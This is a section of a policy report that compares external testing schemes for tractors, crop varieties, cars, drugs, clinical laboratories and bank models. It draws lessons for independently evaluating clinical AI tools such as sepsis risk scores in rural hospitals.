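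Under Nebraska Revised Statutes' *Tractor model test results; board; duties* (2019), a board of engineers compares a tractor's test results with the manufacturer's claims about power and fuel use, and recommends refusing a permit if any claim is false. The test sets no minimum standard of quality, so a weak tractor can go on sale if its maker describes it honestly.

### Crop varieties

A variety of wheat that does well in one county can do badly in the next, so universities in American farming states run variety trials at several sites each year. Seed companies usually pay a fee for each variety they enter. At each site, researchers sow every variety in several small plots, placed at random so that a patch of good soil doesn't favour one variety. They weigh the harvest and publish the yields for each site, usually with the smallest difference in yield that is unlikely to be due to chance.

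Growers need the results for each site because the variety with the highest average yield may not be the best one for their land. Suppose variety A yields 15 bushels an acre more than variety B at six wet sites, and B yields 10 more than A at four dry ones. A is ahead by an average of 5 bushels an acre across all ten sites, but a farmer on dry land should plant B. Growers also do better to look at several years of results, because a dry summer favours different varieties from a wet one.

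This arrangement comes closest of the five to local evaluation, though farmers still have to judge which trial site is most like their own farm. The trials' effect on harvests is hard to estimate. Yields have risen greatly, but better breeding, fertiliser and machinery would have raised them even without the trials.

### Cars

Two American organizations crash-test new cars and publish the results by model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a federal agency, has done so since the late 1970s and now awards up to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began its own ratings in the 1990s. Car insurers fund it and have a direct interest in the results because they pay many of the injury claims. Both organizations generally buy the cars from dealers so that a manufacturer cannot send in a specially strengthened one.

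Researchers can check crash ratings against real deaths, which is an unusual advantage. In 1994 Charles Kahane, an analyst at the federal agency, studied head-on collisions between cars that had done well in its tests and cars that had done badly. When the cars weighed about the same, the driver of the better-rated one was roughly 20 to 25% less likely to die. This shows that the tests reflect real differences in safety, but not how much safer the ratings made cars, since regulations and new technology were changing them too.

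Manufacturers can also design for the test. In 2012 the insurers' institute began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier, and carmakers strengthened that corner. The institute later ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had its top rating for the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Similarly, a developer that knew which hospitals' records a public lab used could tune its model to those hospitals.

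### Drug reviews

The Drug Effectiveness Review Project (DERP) began in 2003, when state Medicaid programmes, which cover people on low incomes, expected their spending on prescription drugs to grow by about 14 to 15% a year. Each state had to decide which of several similar drugs to favour. Oregon had already commissioned reviews of the evidence, and other states joined it to share the cost.

*Stretching State Health Care Dollars* (Silow-Carroll and Alteras, 2004) reports that each member of the project paid about $96,000 a year for three years. The reviews did not start until ten members had signed up, which protected the first states from paying for everyone else. By July 2004 the project had 13 members, including two non-profit organisations, and an income of about $1.25 million a year. It planned to review 25 classes of drugs in the three years, at about $150,000 per class, or $11,500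 per member for each class. A state that commissioned the same reviews alone would have paid 13 times as much.

Members chose which drugs to review and which questions to ask. The researchers could not have a financial interest in the drugs, and they looked for effects on illness and death rather than on laboratory values such as cholesterol. Each review was expected to take about nine months.

Free riding soon became a problem because other states reused the project's published reports without joining or paying, according to Center for Evidence-based Policy's *2023 Annual Report* (2024). The members then decided to keep the reports to themselves. Anyone can still read the full reports from 2003 to 2009, according to OHSU's *DERP Reports*, but those from 2010 to 2018 are mostly for members. This kept the project going, with 13 states still taking part at the end of 2023, but it shut out buyers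 that had not paid. In 2025 members still chose the topics and excluded industry from the meetings, and a sister project that covers other kinds of care included AI among its subjects, according to Center for Evidence-based Policy's *Partnering for Progress* (2026).

A good report does not necessarily change what people do. VanLare, Wong and colleagues (2013) studied prescriptions for ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs. In June 2005 the project reported that three of these drugs had the strongest evidence of preventing deaths. Over the next three months, the share of existing patients taking those three barely changed in any group of states. In the member states that also used preferred drug lists, it fell from 31.4% to 30.5%.

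Preferred drug lists, which make it easier to get Medicaid to pay for some drugs, had a much larger effect. In Arkansas, the share of new patients who received one of the three drugs rose from 38% to 97% after the state introduced its list. VanLare and colleagues conclude that the reviews work when a state combines them with a list.

The paper's evidence that the lists made a difference is stronger than its evidence that the reviews did. One table shows use of the three drugs rising by 12 percentage points after the lists arrived in member states, and by 22 points in states that had lists but did not belong to the project. The table may be mislabelled, because it gives a starting figure of 76% for the member states, while elsewhere the paper gives about 31% for the same states. The study also covers only one class of drugs, and only one member state without a list. Still, it is a useful warning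 for anyone planning a public registry of AI results, because a hospital may ignore a bad result unless someone acts on it, for example by refusing to pay for the product.

### Clinical laboratories

Proficiency testing checks each place that uses a product, while the other four arrangements test the product itself. In 1946, volunteer laboratories in three American states analysed the same 12 blood samples and got substantially different results, many of them unsatisfactory. Pathologists set up a voluntary scheme, and in 1988 Congress extended compulsory testing to most kinds of laboratory, including those in doctors' offices.

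Peterson, Hill and colleagues (2008), in *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States*, describe the procedure.

1. The laboratory subscribes to one of the approved providers. There were 15 in 2007, mostly professional bodies and state health departments.
2. Three times a year, for most tests, the provider sends five samples whose correct values the laboratory does not know.
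3. The laboratory has to analyse them in the same way as patients' samples and return its results.
4. The provider compares these with a reference value or with the results of similar laboratories. To pass, a laboratory usually has to get four of the five within the permitted range.
5. The provider sends the scores to the laboratory and to the federal regulator.

A laboratory that keeps failing can face sanctions. Some states also require enrolment for a licence, as the Washington State Department of Health's *Medical Test Sites* explains.

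Five samples are too few to measure accuracy well, but repeated rounds help. A laboratory that gets 70% of samples right will pass a single round about 53% of the time, but all three rounds in a year only about 15% of the time.

Results under the scheme differed between large and small sites. *Variation in Proficiency Testing Performance by Testing Site* analysed more than 1.2 million scores from 17,058 sites in 1994. Peterson and colleagues report that hospitals and independent laboratories had satisfactory results 97% of the time, compared with 91% at other sites, such as doctors' offices. Results improved at all types of laboratory over the following decade. When laboratory directors investigated repeated failures, they found and corrected a technical problem, such as an instrument fault, in half of the investigations.

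But Peterson and colleagues found no study that clearly showed fewer errors on patients' own samples. Some laboratories may have improved their scores by becoming familiar with the exercise, and some poor performers stopped offering the tests they kept failing. Before 1988 there were reports that laboratories gave the test samples to their best analyst, ran them several times or compared answers with one another. The law now forbids these practices. Although laboratories don't know the correct results, they can still easily recognise the test samples, which usually arrive in different containers and often need a special entry in the computer system.

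Proficiency testing also covers only the analysis, not whether a doctor ordered the right test, a nurse labelled the tube correctly or anyone acted on the result. A scheme fixed in law can become outdated. The government drew up its list of tests subject to compulsory proficiency testing in 1992 and had not updated it by 2008, when laboratories routinely used many newer tests.

### The FDIC's proposal for small banks

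An American bank regulator has considered a similar arrangement for models. In July 2020 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many small banks, asked for views on a voluntary certification programme. A joint public and private body would write standards, and certifiers would check models and technology suppliers against them. The FDIC's *Request for Information on Standard Setting and Voluntary Certification for Models* presented the programme as a way to help banks, particularly community banks, adopt technology. The agency thought certification could allow more of them to work with outside suppliers, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Seeking Feedback on Voluntary Certification Program for Innovation* (2020).

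The small banks' trade association, ICBA, supported the idea. ICBA (2020) told the FDIC that working with outside suppliers and new models brought a "tremendous burden" as well as benefits. It said certification could make vetting suppliers easier (Independent Banker, *ICBA supports FDIC program for third-party compliance*, 2020).

No such programme appears to have followed. In August 2021 the FDIC and the other federal bank regulators published a guide to help community banks vet technology companies, but the banks still had to do the vetting themselves. The episode shows that small buyers wanted a shared check, but it doesn't show that one would have worked. A certificate could have spared each bank from asking a supplier the same questions about security and documentation, but someone would still have had to test a loan model on a bank's own borrowers to find out whether it suited them.

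### Differences between AI and the older products

A car's crash test results apply to nearly every owner because how well the car withstands a crash depends little on who owns it. Results from NIST's face recognition tests also apply across users, within limits. But a sepsis score's accuracy depends on the hospital that uses it, so a single national rating would not be a reliable guide for every hospital, just as a single national ranking of wheat varieties would not be for every farm.

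Crop trials suggest a better format, in which a public body tests each model at perhaps 20 hospitals of different kinds and publishes each hospital's results separately. But farmers know which features of a site matter most, such as soil and rainfall, while nobody has a validated measure of how similar two hospitals are. Farmers can also measure the outcome by weighing the grain, which is much simpler than labelling sepsis cases.

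Rapid change is a bigger problem for some AI products than for others. In Nebraska, tighter emission rules led manufacturers to introduce new tractor models every three to five years. A $24,000 test of a tractor that sells for four years costs $6,000 a year. Testing an AI product at that price every month, because each month brought a new version, would cost $288,000 a year. This is an obstacle for products built on language models, because the supplier can replace the underlying model within weeks. It matters much less for many risk scores. More than 100 organisations were still running Epic's first sepsis model three years after the second came out. A nine-month review of that first model, like the drug project's reviews, would have been useful for years.

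### Features that could carry over

A test before sale could work for AI if the authority that required it controlled enough of the market. A manufacturer that refused Nebraska's test lost all of the state's many farmers as customers. A state could start with the hospitals that receive its rural health grants. It could also copy Nebraska's practice of testing the seller's own claims, so it would not have to decide how good a model has to be. But it would first have to define the terms in those claims. In the dispute over Epic's first sepsis model, for example, a board of engineers could not have called the company's claim false without deciding how to determine when sepsis began.

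Temporary permits would suit software that changes often. A developer could release an update immediately if it agreed to submit the new version for testing by a set date. If the result was bad, the developer would have to tell every customer and either repair the product or refund the fee. Notifying 500 hospitals is easier than recalling 500 tractors, but a repair or refund would not put things right for a patient whose condition the software had already missed.

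Insurers are a less promising source of money for AI tests than they were for car tests. A car insurer learns about a crash within days and pays for much of the damage. When a model fails to flag a patient with sepsis, the hospital's liability insurer may never hear of it, because the family may not know that software was involved and the doctors might have missed the illness anyway. Health insurers have some reason to contribute because they pay for longer hospital stays. But a patient may change insurer, and every other insurer in the area would benefit from the test even if it didn't contribute.

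Buyers who pool their money look more likely to pay. If each of the roughly 1,350 critical access hospitals in the United States contributed $1,000 a year, they would raise $1.35 million, slightly more than the drug project's members paid in 2004. At that project's cost per review, this would cover about nine products a year. Members could keep the reports private for a year and then publish them, which would give others some reason to join without permanently excluding those that don't. Most support centres for electronic records failed to find further funding when their federal grants ended, so a renewable subscription would be safer than a single grant.

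The same money would buy less evidence about AI, however. The drug researchers reviewed trials that others had already paid for. Published tests of AI in rural hospitals are so rare that a similar project would have to run most of the tests itself, at several sites.

Samples from outside could test what the other methods miss. A testing body could write records for 20 fictional patients, including their laboratory results, and send them to every hospital using a particular sepsis model. Each hospital would load them into a test copy of its record system and return the scores. If the scores differed from the developer's, the hospital might have an outdated version, a missing blood test or results in the wrong units. Nobody would have to read a chart, because the correct score is whatever the developer's model gives for those inputs. A hospital that had retrained the model would need its own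 set of correct scores, which the developer could calculate.

This would cost little per hospital. If the cases cost $200,000 a year to write and maintain and 1,000 hospitals used them, each would pay $200 a year plus a few hours of staff time. The body would have to change the cases regularly so that developers and hospitals could not prepare for them. It would also have to keep them out of the live system, because a nurse might respond to an alert about a patient who did not exist. The check would therefore miss any fault that affected only the live connection to the laboratory.

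Like the laboratory samples, the fictional patients would test only one step of a longer process. A hospital could return 20 correct scores even if its model missed half of the hospital's real sepsis cases. For imaging software, the outside body could measure accuracy by sending scans with confirmed diagnoses, but those scans would not come from the hospital's own scanner.
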